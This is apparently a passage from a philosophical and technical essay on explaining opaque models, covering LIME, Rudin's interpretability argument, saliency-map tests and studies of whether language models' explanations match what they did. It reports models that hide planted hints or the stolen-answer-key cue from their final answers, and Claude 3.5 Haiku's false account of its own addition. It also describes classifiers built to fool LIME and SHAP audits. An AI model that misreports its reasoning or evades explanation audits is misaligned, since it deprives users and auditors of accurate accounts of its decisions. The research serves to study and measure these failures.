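The first term, the loss, measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near $x$. The second is a penalty for complexity. With a linear surrogate, the loss is

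$$L_x(f, g) = \sum_{z} w(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad w(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the CV, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words the copy kept. The copy's weight is $w(z)$, $D$ is its distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty is zero if the surrogate stays within the word limit and infinite otherwise. Checking every possible set of words would take too long, so LIME selects the words with a standard shortcut called Lasso and then calculates their amounts by least squares.

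LIME adjusts the surrogate $g$ to match a column of scores from the model $f$, but it does not change $f$. The same CV will get the same score tomorrow whether or not LIME explains it today.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that separated online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation exposed a serious fault, but running LIME did not repair it. To fix the classifier, people had to delete misleading words from the data and retrain it.

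### Peters's argument from the missing feedback

Peters calls the work of an explanation system purely epistemic, meaning that the system tries to find out what the model does but cannot alter it. The argument against equal opacity then runs:

1. People who give a reason for a decision tend to commit themselves to it, and the commitment influences their later decisions.
2. A reason that was wrong about the first decision can therefore become a more accurate guide to later ones.
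3. An explanation system works out a model's reasons from outside and has no influence on the model.
4. If the system names the wrong factor, its explanations stay wrong until a person finds and corrects the mistake.
5. People's explanations can therefore sometimes predict later decisions significantly better than an explanation system's can.

The experiments on faces and political opinions give the first two premises some support, though none tested whether a reason carries over to a new case. The third premise is plainly true of LIME.

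Peters illustrates the fourth with a model that predicts whether people leaving prison will reoffend. In the existing records, criminal history, age and ethnicity are all correlated. The model relies on ethnicity, but the explanation system cites age. Because of the correlation, someone who believes the explanation will still predict many of the model's outputs correctly. They will be wrong about people whose age and ethnicity suggest different predictions, and will keep making this mistake because the explanation can't make the model start using age.

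In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, included race as a factor and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica identified the wrong factor even though its model imitated the scores fairly well.

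LIME would probably avoid this mistake. ProPublica fitted its model to real records, in which race, age and criminal history are correlated. LIME generates its own cases by removing features at random, which largely breaks those correlations. If a model ignores age, removing age from a record leaves the score unchanged, so LIME should give age little or no weight. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features each one used, and it recovered more than 90% of those features.

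But LIME can go wrong in other ways. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image by hiding patches of it, and no list of patches can show that the colour of the whole picture mattered. A linear surrogate may also fit badly if the model behaves very irregularly even among very similar cases. Peters's fourth premise holds for these errors too, because running LIME again would not correct them. Finding out how often explanation systems make errors on large opaque models needs separate tests.

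### The reoffending case in numbers

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the missing feedback could matter. The model always follows ethnicity, so a reader who expects it to follow age will be right only when age and ethnicity point to the same decision. Suppose they do in 90% of the old records. If the model is then used in a region where age and ethnicity are unrelated, they might agree in only 50% of cases, and the explanation would predict the model's decisions no better than a coin toss.

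Now suppose a parole officer has the same hidden reliance on ethnicity and also cites age. Afterwards the officer really does go by age in a share $s$ of decisions and falls back on ethnicity in the rest. The stated reason then predicts the officer's decisions with accuracy

$$s + (1 - s)c$$

If $s$ is 0.6, accuracy is 0.96 in the old region and 0.80 in the new one, compared with 0.90 and 0.50 for the model. The officer's effort removes 60% of the wrong predictions in both regions, but it raises accuracy more in the new region because it had more of them.

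The formula assumes that the officer is as likely to go by age when it conflicts with ethnicity as when it doesn't. An officer who goes by age mainly when the two agree may feel consistent without becoming much more predictable. In the worst case, accuracy would be only 0.90 in the old region and 0.60 in the new one. The calculation depends on how often people follow their stated reason when they would rather decide otherwise. No experiment has measured this for parole officers or hiring managers, and 0.6 is only an example.

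It also assumes that both explanations start out equally accurate. If the explanation system began at 0.9 and the officer at 0.5, the officer would reach 0.80 with the same effort and still be less accurate than the system. To match it, the officer would have to go by age in 80% of decisions. Peters considers a general form of this objection, that explanation systems may be better at finding the real factors and so may not need to influence anything. He replies that self-regulation developed partly to make complicated and sometimes deceptive minds easier to predict, so the complexity of human brains doesn't show that people's explanations are worse. That is a fair reply to an argument from complexity alone, but it doesn't establish which kind of explanation starts out more accurate.

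### Why designers leave the feedback out

Engineers could in principle make a model's outputs follow its explanations, but Peters thinks this would usually defeat the purpose of having the model. Companies use opaque models because complicated combinations of factors can make predictions more accurate. If a short list of reasons determined every output, the model would have to ignore all other factors and would lose that advantage, and the company could use the list instead of the model.

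Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that was completely faithful to a model would compute everything the model computes, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. Rudin adds that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

"Must be wrong" is too strong a claim about explanations in general. For example, Rudin points out that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is. That statement is accurate and useful to a judge, but it could not replace COMPAS. The argument works best against a single surrogate meant to imitate the whole model. LIME builds a new surrogate for each case, so even if every surrogate were perfect for its own case, the company would still need the opaque model to build the next one.

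*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a system, TICL³, in which a simple equation makes the decision. TICL³ works on tables of data in which each row is a case. It starts with TabICLv2, an opaque network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. The network supplies predictions for the equation to match and selects up to 400 earlier cases that resemble the new one. TICL³ fits one linear equation to all the earlier cases, corrects it using the similar ones and uses the corrected equation to decide.

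If the equation takes ten points off an applicant's score for lack of experience, that is the actual reason the score is ten points lower. Across 386 tests, using the equations was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than using TabICLv2's predictions. So a company can make a simple explanation binding with a modest loss of accuracy, though it still needs the opaque model because TICL³ uses it to build each equation.

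TICL³ still doesn't give the opaque model anything like a manager's self-control. The network is unchanged, except that it no longer makes the final decision. The earlier steps also remain partly opaque. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the equation does not show how a feature influenced the choice of similar cases, so even a feature with a weight of zero may have affected the result. For example, an applicant's age could be missing from the equation and still have determined whom the system compared them with.

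### Whether accuracy requires opacity

Peters's explanation for the missing feedback assumes that more accurate models are more opaque. Peters grants this to the defenders of equal opacity for the sake of argument, but sympathizes with Rudin, who calls it a myth that accuracy must come at the expense of interpretability. Rudin's claim mainly concerns data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team much more, because it let them find and correct mistakes in the data.

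Rudin's best-known example is a model that an algorithm called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. These three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The comparison is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about deep networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is a black box because the company keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated to understand.

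Eisenberg and colleagues' tests include stronger competing models. The table shows average accuracy (in per cent) on four collections of data sets. TabICLv2 and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, are opaque. The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate contribution for each feature, and logistic regression uses one equation for all cases.

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
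|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

How much performance a company gives up by using a readable model depends on which one it chooses. Logistic regression is 6 to 11 points behind the best opaque model, whereas TICL³ is at most 1.6 points behind and is ahead of CatBoost on all four collections. The tests used at most 1,600 training cases each, so the gaps might differ with more data.

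Other recent comparisons also give mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) tested an interpretable neural network on seven data sets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. The network matched the best opaque model on one data set (0.752 against 0.751) but was well behind it on another (0.878 against 0.942). *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a version of an opaque network that loses at most 0.12 points of accuracy across 55 data sets. This version shows how much weight it gave each earlier case, which may not tell a rejected applicant which of their qualifications fell short.

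Empirical studies have not found a clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability, according to Buijsman (2026) in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, although surveys such as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still state that one generally exists. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but readable ones lost only a limited amount of accuracy. For data in tables, then, Rudin is right that good accuracy doesn't require opacity, although the best results often still come from opaque models. Images and free text are harder. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

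Readable models can also require more computation and more expert time, as Rudin acknowledges. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, found that models designed to use few terms took significantly longer to train. A readable model can also show exactly which features it uses and still use the wrong ones. Eisenberg and colleagues set up four artificial tasks in which they knew which features had produced the right answer for each case. LIME's explanations of TabICLv2 identified those features better than the TICL³ equations did on all four tasks, though only barely on one.

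If Rudin is right about a particular task, defenders of the equal-opacity claim can no longer say that society must accept after-the-fact explanations to get accurate predictions. Peters's contrast between people and machines also weakens, because a model made of three rules is more predictable than any self-regulating manager, since the rules predict every decision correctly from the first day.

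Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, Rudin and co-authors restate the first proposal so that whoever wants to use a black box must prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. They expect that black boxes would then rarely be used for these decisions.

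### One person compared with one machine

Peters concludes only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent. Machines could still be more transparent and more accurate overall. This refutes the claim that people are never more transparent than opaque models, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator should demand more from a recruitment model than from a manager, because that depends on how often human explanations are more transparent.

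The argument also compares a single person with a single system and sets aside combinations of the two. Peters notes that, on Rudin's view, people might check an interpretable model and correct it, so the people and the model together would have a regulative effect that the model alone lacks. Peters replies that a person and a model taken separately would still differ in this respect.

An explanation system does not change the model it explains, but the comparison with people is not quite even. For people, Peters relies on colleagues who notice inconsistencies and complain about them, but for machines the argument excludes the engineers who might notice a wrong explanation and retrain the model. A manager who hears a complaint can still change their own conduct, whereas someone else has to change the model. For a rejected applicant, though, it matters more whether the correction happens than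 who makes it. People can build such feedback around a model, and newer training methods can build it into one, so its absence reflects the usual design rather than a limit of machines in general.

Adding a person does not guarantee that anyone will correct the model either. Buijsman describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. A recruiter who has stopped paying attention is unlikely to notice that the model's decisions don't match the reasons given for them.

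### Comparisons since 2022

Peters found in 2022 that no one had directly compared human and machine explanations, and no one seems to have done so since. The closest substitute is two separate lines of research on how well people and language models can report how much weight they give different factors.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers inferred from the choices which process each person had used. The reports varied a good deal in accuracy, but they were often highly accurate, and more so than a group of decision scientists had predicted. These results are more favorable to human self-knowledge than those of the experiments with stockings, perhaps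 because these participants had real differences to choose between.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked a similar question about two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random preferences about five features, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on examples of the characters' choices without stating the preferences. The models then made new choices for the characters and, in separate conversations, reported how much weight they gave each feature. Reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. After extra training on accurate reports about other characters, the correlations rose to about 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is 0.80,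 from work by Morris and colleagues.

These figures do not show that people and trained models are now about equal, because the human figure is the best on record, the tasks were different, and the models were reporting preferences that researchers had just given them. The models were also explaining their own choices, whereas LIME explains a model from outside. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that training may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case the models were recalling a fact and not monitoring how they chose. That matters less for prediction than for claims about introspection, since a recalled description can be just as accurate. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures prediction more directly and finds that language models' self-explanations help people or other models predict a model's behaviour, but it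 has no human explanations to compare them with.

Neither study could have detected a regulative effect of reports on later choices. Morris and colleagues' participants chose first and reported afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues kept every choice and every report in a separate conversation so that the models' reports could not be inferred from their earlier choices. This also prevented any report from influencing a later choice.

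## Tests of whether explanations match what the model did

Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had chosen the characters' preferences themselves. Nobody has a comparable record of what a recruitment model learned from a company's old files. If the model's rejection letters give lack of experience as the reason, someone has to find out indirectly whether inexperience lowered the scores.

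### Testing without an answer key

The obvious test is to change whatever the explanation cites and run the model again. If the reason given in the letter is the word "trainee", an auditor can delete that word from the CV. If the score doesn't change, the explanation looks wrong. But the CV may also give last year as the applicant's graduation date, and either sign of inexperience may be enough to produce the low score. Deleting one would then leave the score the same, even though the model used both.

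The deletion test assumes that each part of the input contributes separately to the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fits language models badly. A model may still label a text as positive after every word that expresses a feeling has been deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training. It may also change its answer when someone removes a comma or sends the same question twice. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can count against an explanation that cited the deleted words. But a changed answer is weak evidence for the explanation if deleting a comma might have had the same effect. An auditor would need to repeat each run and compare the effect of the deletion with the effects of harmless edits.

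*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) applied consistency checks to language models' explanations of their own answers. The results depended heavily on the model and the data, and the paper concludes that people cannot generally trust such explanations.

Researchers can also replace the numbers a model learned in training with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned. Another test is to introduce a cause deliberately, for example by adding a hint to a question that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

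A fourth test needs no access to the causes. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do on changed inputs. Suppose a predictor learns that the recruitment model rejected a CV, then sees the same CV with three more years of experience. In phase one, the predictor guesses the model's decision on the changed CV without any explanation. In phase two, the predictor reads the model's explanation of the original rejection and guesses again. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the shares of correct guesses in the two phases, then

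$$\text{gain} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{1 - A_1}$$

If a predictor gets 80 out of 100 predictions right unaided and 84 with explanations, the explanations have raised accuracy by four percentage points and removed a fifth of the errors. Phase one, which measures unaided accuracy, matters because someone who expects the same decision again will often be right. Zerilli's standard, that an explanation should let people predict clearly better than chance, omits this step, so an explanation could meet it without improving on what people could already predict.

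### Heat maps and lists of features

Feature attributions score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, this is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several kinds of saliency map by randomizing the weights of image-recognition networks layer by layer, starting from the output.

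Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network, as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's later layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. The result for Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, was ambiguous. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were destroyed, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as counting for or against the answer.

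Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorize shuffled labels for the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of the saliency maps. People had found the maps convincing largely because the maps traced the outlines of objects.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the randomization test can show. In its experiments, each picture contained several objects, but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed, as did plain gradients. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the task. Failing the original test is still a good reason not to use a method to debug that network, but passing shows only that the map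 depends on the model, and such a map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately deceive two of the best-known explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Both methods run the model on artificial variations of a record, many of which look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detected which records were artificial. The classifiers used race to decide about real people but a harmless factor to decide about artificial records, so the harmless factor appeared in the explanations. LIME's artificial cases protect it from the mistake ProPublica may have made about COMPAS, but they also give a dishonest developer a way to hide how a model treats real people.

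Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2024. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond to a change in a feature.

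A model $f$ with only one input makes this easier to see. Suppose it scores applicants by years of experience alone, the baseline is six years and the applicant has two. Completeness forces the attribution to be

$$f(2) - f(6)$$

If that comes to −20, the applicant learns that having two years instead of six lowered their score by 20 points. They don't learn whether a third year would help, because $f(3)$ isn't in the formula and a flexible model could take any value there. The theorem shows what can happen, and many real models are less erratic. But for an applicant who wants to know what to change, running the model on a changed CV is more reliable than reading the attribution, and Bilodeau and colleagues make a similar recommendation.

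In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that SHAP may list different important features for the same decision when run with different random seeds. They also describe a bank that tells a rejected borrower to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, but doesn't disclose that being male would have been enough for approval. Both examples are illustrations, and the paper doesn't estimate how often such things happen.

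In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want researchers to focus on verifying what models produce instead of explaining it afterwards. They argue that if an explanatory model were completely faithful to the model it explains, that model would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Like Rudin, who claims that explanations must be wrong, they overlook incomplete explanations that are still useful. The prediction test can measure how useful these are.

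Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran that test on attributions for three small open language models that answered questions about passages. They used a method related to SHAP to find the most influential part of each passage and reported it in a standard sentence. Another AI model was given that sentence and had to predict the answer to a different question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage raised the predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word raised or lowered it by about one point at most. When a language model rewrote the attributions as more fluent prose, the gain was only about two points.

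As of 2026, attributions can be informative, but this has to be shown for each combination of method, model and unit of text. In hiring, Hong and Roth's results suggest that a letter quoting the decisive line of a CV would be more informative than one listing the words "trainee" and "supervisor".

### What language models leave out

Language models can also explain their answers in words, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations by adding something to the prompt that could sway the answer and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and justified it without mentioning the pattern. The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings made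 much the same mistake, since position influenced their choice but they gave other reasons for it.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own answer can hardly be expected to match how it reached that answer. The model produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by predicting one piece of text after another. If it has no access to information about how it reached the answer, the explanation can't reflect that information. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. As an example, he cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real, and were told that they were.

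A model that explains an answer in the same conversation uses the same learned weights that produced the answer, and it can draw on intermediate results stored while it was reading the question. Experiments are needed to show whether it uses any of this to describe what it did.

In at least one case, a model's explanation does not seem to match what it did. Researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another used a memorized fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Nisbett and Wilson's participants had likewise given the standard explanation. The researchers found no sign of carrying, though tracing misses part of what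 happens inside the model.

The false account of the addition would do well on a prediction test, because anyone who believed it would expect correct sums, and the model usually produces them. The account would mislead only someone trying to work out where the model goes wrong, because rough estimation produces different mistakes from forgetting to carry.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are better at mentioning planted cues that influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Later that year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

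*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended Anthropic's test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another was presented as coming from a stolen answer key. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, according to the main judge, another AI model. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

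The result also depends on how the cases are judged. Young's alternative method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models. The table shows the share of cases in which each method found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | Main AI judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
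| Answer hidden in the question's data tags | 70% | 60% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| Stolen answer key | 79% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint, probably because the word search accepts any mention of a professor, whereas the main judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Similarly, a manager who mentions an applicant's accent in passing has not admitted that it decided the outcome. Young's two methods give acknowledgement rates of 75% and 95% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the higher rates to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single figure can therefore describe how often reasoning models disclose what influenced them.

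The figures may also count some honest models as evasive. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model might switch answers because of a small change in wording, in which case the hint itself had no influence for the model to report. This is unlikely to explain most of the cases where models don't mention the hint, since a random switch would land on the suggested answer only some of the time.

The final answers that users read are often less informative than the reasoning. A rough word search found a reference to the hint in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just keep their answers to multiple-choice questions short. Either way, a rejected applicant who gets only the letter would miss most of what an auditor could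 find in the reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, and as models get better at ignoring them, there are fewer cases to study. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in models' responses to standard questions. For example, a model might give the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justify each with different reasoning. Reasoning models contradicted themselves less often than other models, but still did so.

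### How much self-explanations help, and whom

An explanation can leave out one influence on a model's answer and still describe the others well enough to be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the largest recent test of this. Eighteen language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose between two answers for cases from seven data sets, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five AI models then predicted those models' answers for similar cases from the same data, most of which differed from the original cases in one or two features.

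Every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points and removing 11 to 37% of their errors. The average reduction in errors was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer consistently. Knowing Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have removed only 78% of the errors, and the model's explanations removed 36%. Between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted incorrectly after reading them.

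The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Predictors did slightly better with the original explanations. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of errors and those from unrelated models removed 31.7%, the largest difference among the five families. The smallest difference was 1.7 points, for Gemma 3, whose models don't reason separately before answering.

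This counts against Sarkar's strong claim, because a model with no information about how it reached its answers should have no advantage over an outsider in explaining them. But the advantage is small, since outsiders' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit, perhaps because models trained on similar text use similar criteria. Timothy Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses about as well as strangers do, and this is nearly true of these models too.

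All the predictors in that study were AI models, and people may benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test with both people and AI models. They used yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With explanations, prediction accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two AI judges and about 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may come from the judges' greater willingness to guess, since the weaker one's accuracy without explanations was only 41% on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

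Twenty-eight people did the same task with explanations by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. Some relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For instance, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

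The study is small, and GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the two-point gain may not hold for newer ones. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an applicant who feels sure they understand a rejection has less reason to challenge it. The AI judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from AI predictors are a poor guide to what people learn from an explanation.

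The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared reasoning written before the answer with justifications written afterwards. The table lists their results for an AI predictor alongside those of the other two studies.

| Who predicted | Explanations | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI models | Self-explanations by 18 recent models | 4 to 11 |
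| Weaker AI judge | Self-explanations by three older models | about 30 |
| Stronger AI judge | Self-explanations by three older models | about 15 |
| 28 people | Self-explanations by GPT-4 | 2 |
| One AI model | Justifications after the answer, three small models | 3 to 4 |
| One AI model | Reasoning before the answer, three small models | 18 to 24 |

Much of the benefit from written reasoning came from the information it contained about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18, so six points of the benefit were specific to Llama. In Hong and Roth's other study, reasoning had no advantage over justifications, so the large gap in the table may be limited to questions about a given text.

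### Being wrong and staying wrong

One of the moral dilemmas in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* involved a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

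The prediction test showed that GPT-5.2's explanation was wrong when it gave it. Peters is concerned with a different failure, that nothing later makes a wrong explanation true. A person who had cited the same principle might have felt bound by it to go straight the second time too. GPT-5.2 answered the two questions separately, so its first explanation could not influence its second choice.

A small change to the two-phase test would separate these failures. Researchers could score the same explanation twice, on decisions from before anyone gave it and on equally difficult decisions from afterwards:

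$$R = A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}$$

$R$ is positive when a manager starts to act on a stated reason, even if the reason was false at first. It is zero, apart from chance, for a recruitment model that LIME explains, whether or not LIME found the right factor. If LIME was right, the lack of correction does no harm until the company retrains the model, when someone will have to test the explanations again.

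## Whether an AI explanation can state a reason

Suppose a test confirms LIME's explanation that the word "trainee" lowered the rejected CV's score. The explanation is then faithful, but it may only name a cause. Ice on a road can cause a crash, but ice doesn't act for reasons. A manager who cites inexperience means that it seemed to count against hiring the applicant. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in a model corresponds to this judgment, and the answer affects how much an applicant can infer from the letter.

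### Describing a model as if it had beliefs

Zerilli thinks explanations of models can take the same form as explanations of people. Something in a model can play the part that a belief plays when we interpret a person, and Zerilli thinks we may speak of beliefs wherever that makes the model easier to predict. Zerilli does not claim that machines literally have beliefs and desires. For example, an image classifier relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, because the wolf photographs in its training data generally had snowy backgrounds. LIME revealed this, and Zerilli restates the finding as reasoning: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow, so the animal is a wolf. Anyone who knows a little about wolves can see that this reasoning is bad.

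On this account, a network that scores prisoners for parole would have two sorts of belief. Its beliefs about the case are the facts fed into it, such as the prisoner's age. Its background beliefs are the generalisations it learned in training, for instance that people over 21 whose offence is rated above 8 on a ten-point scale are high-risk. Zerilli concedes that such a network desires little more than to assign a score, but argues that this goal still matters to the explanation. A parole officer with the same beliefs might secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, so we need to know what the officer wants before we can predict the decision.

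The wolf example works just as well without mentioning beliefs. Saying "the classifier relies on snow" exposes the same fault, and Zerilli accepts that such an explanation can also be good enough. The argument therefore supports describing models in the language of reasons when that is convenient, but it doesn't show that doing so adds anything to a list of the factors a model depends on.

### Herbert's disagreement with the system

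In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) have a more practical motive for wanting reasons. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who makes the final decision on applicants after a system has ranked them. The system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of a hidden bias. Herbert follows its ranking because an organisation he rightly trusts has accredited the system. He knows he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't morally responsible for the discrimination, and that possibly nobody is.

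If an explanation listed April's college, hobbies and postcode as the main factors, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system ranked similar candidates.

In a second version of the story, Herbert has already put April in his top three because of her work experience, her grades from Yale, her knowledge of a foreign language and her time working abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as that people with this combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues admit that he could sometimes go by the system's track record, but that record may be no better than his own, and it is hard to establish how often anyone has picked the best applicant. They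 add that if Herbert can use the system's advice only when he already agrees with it, the company gains nothing by combining his judgment with the system's.

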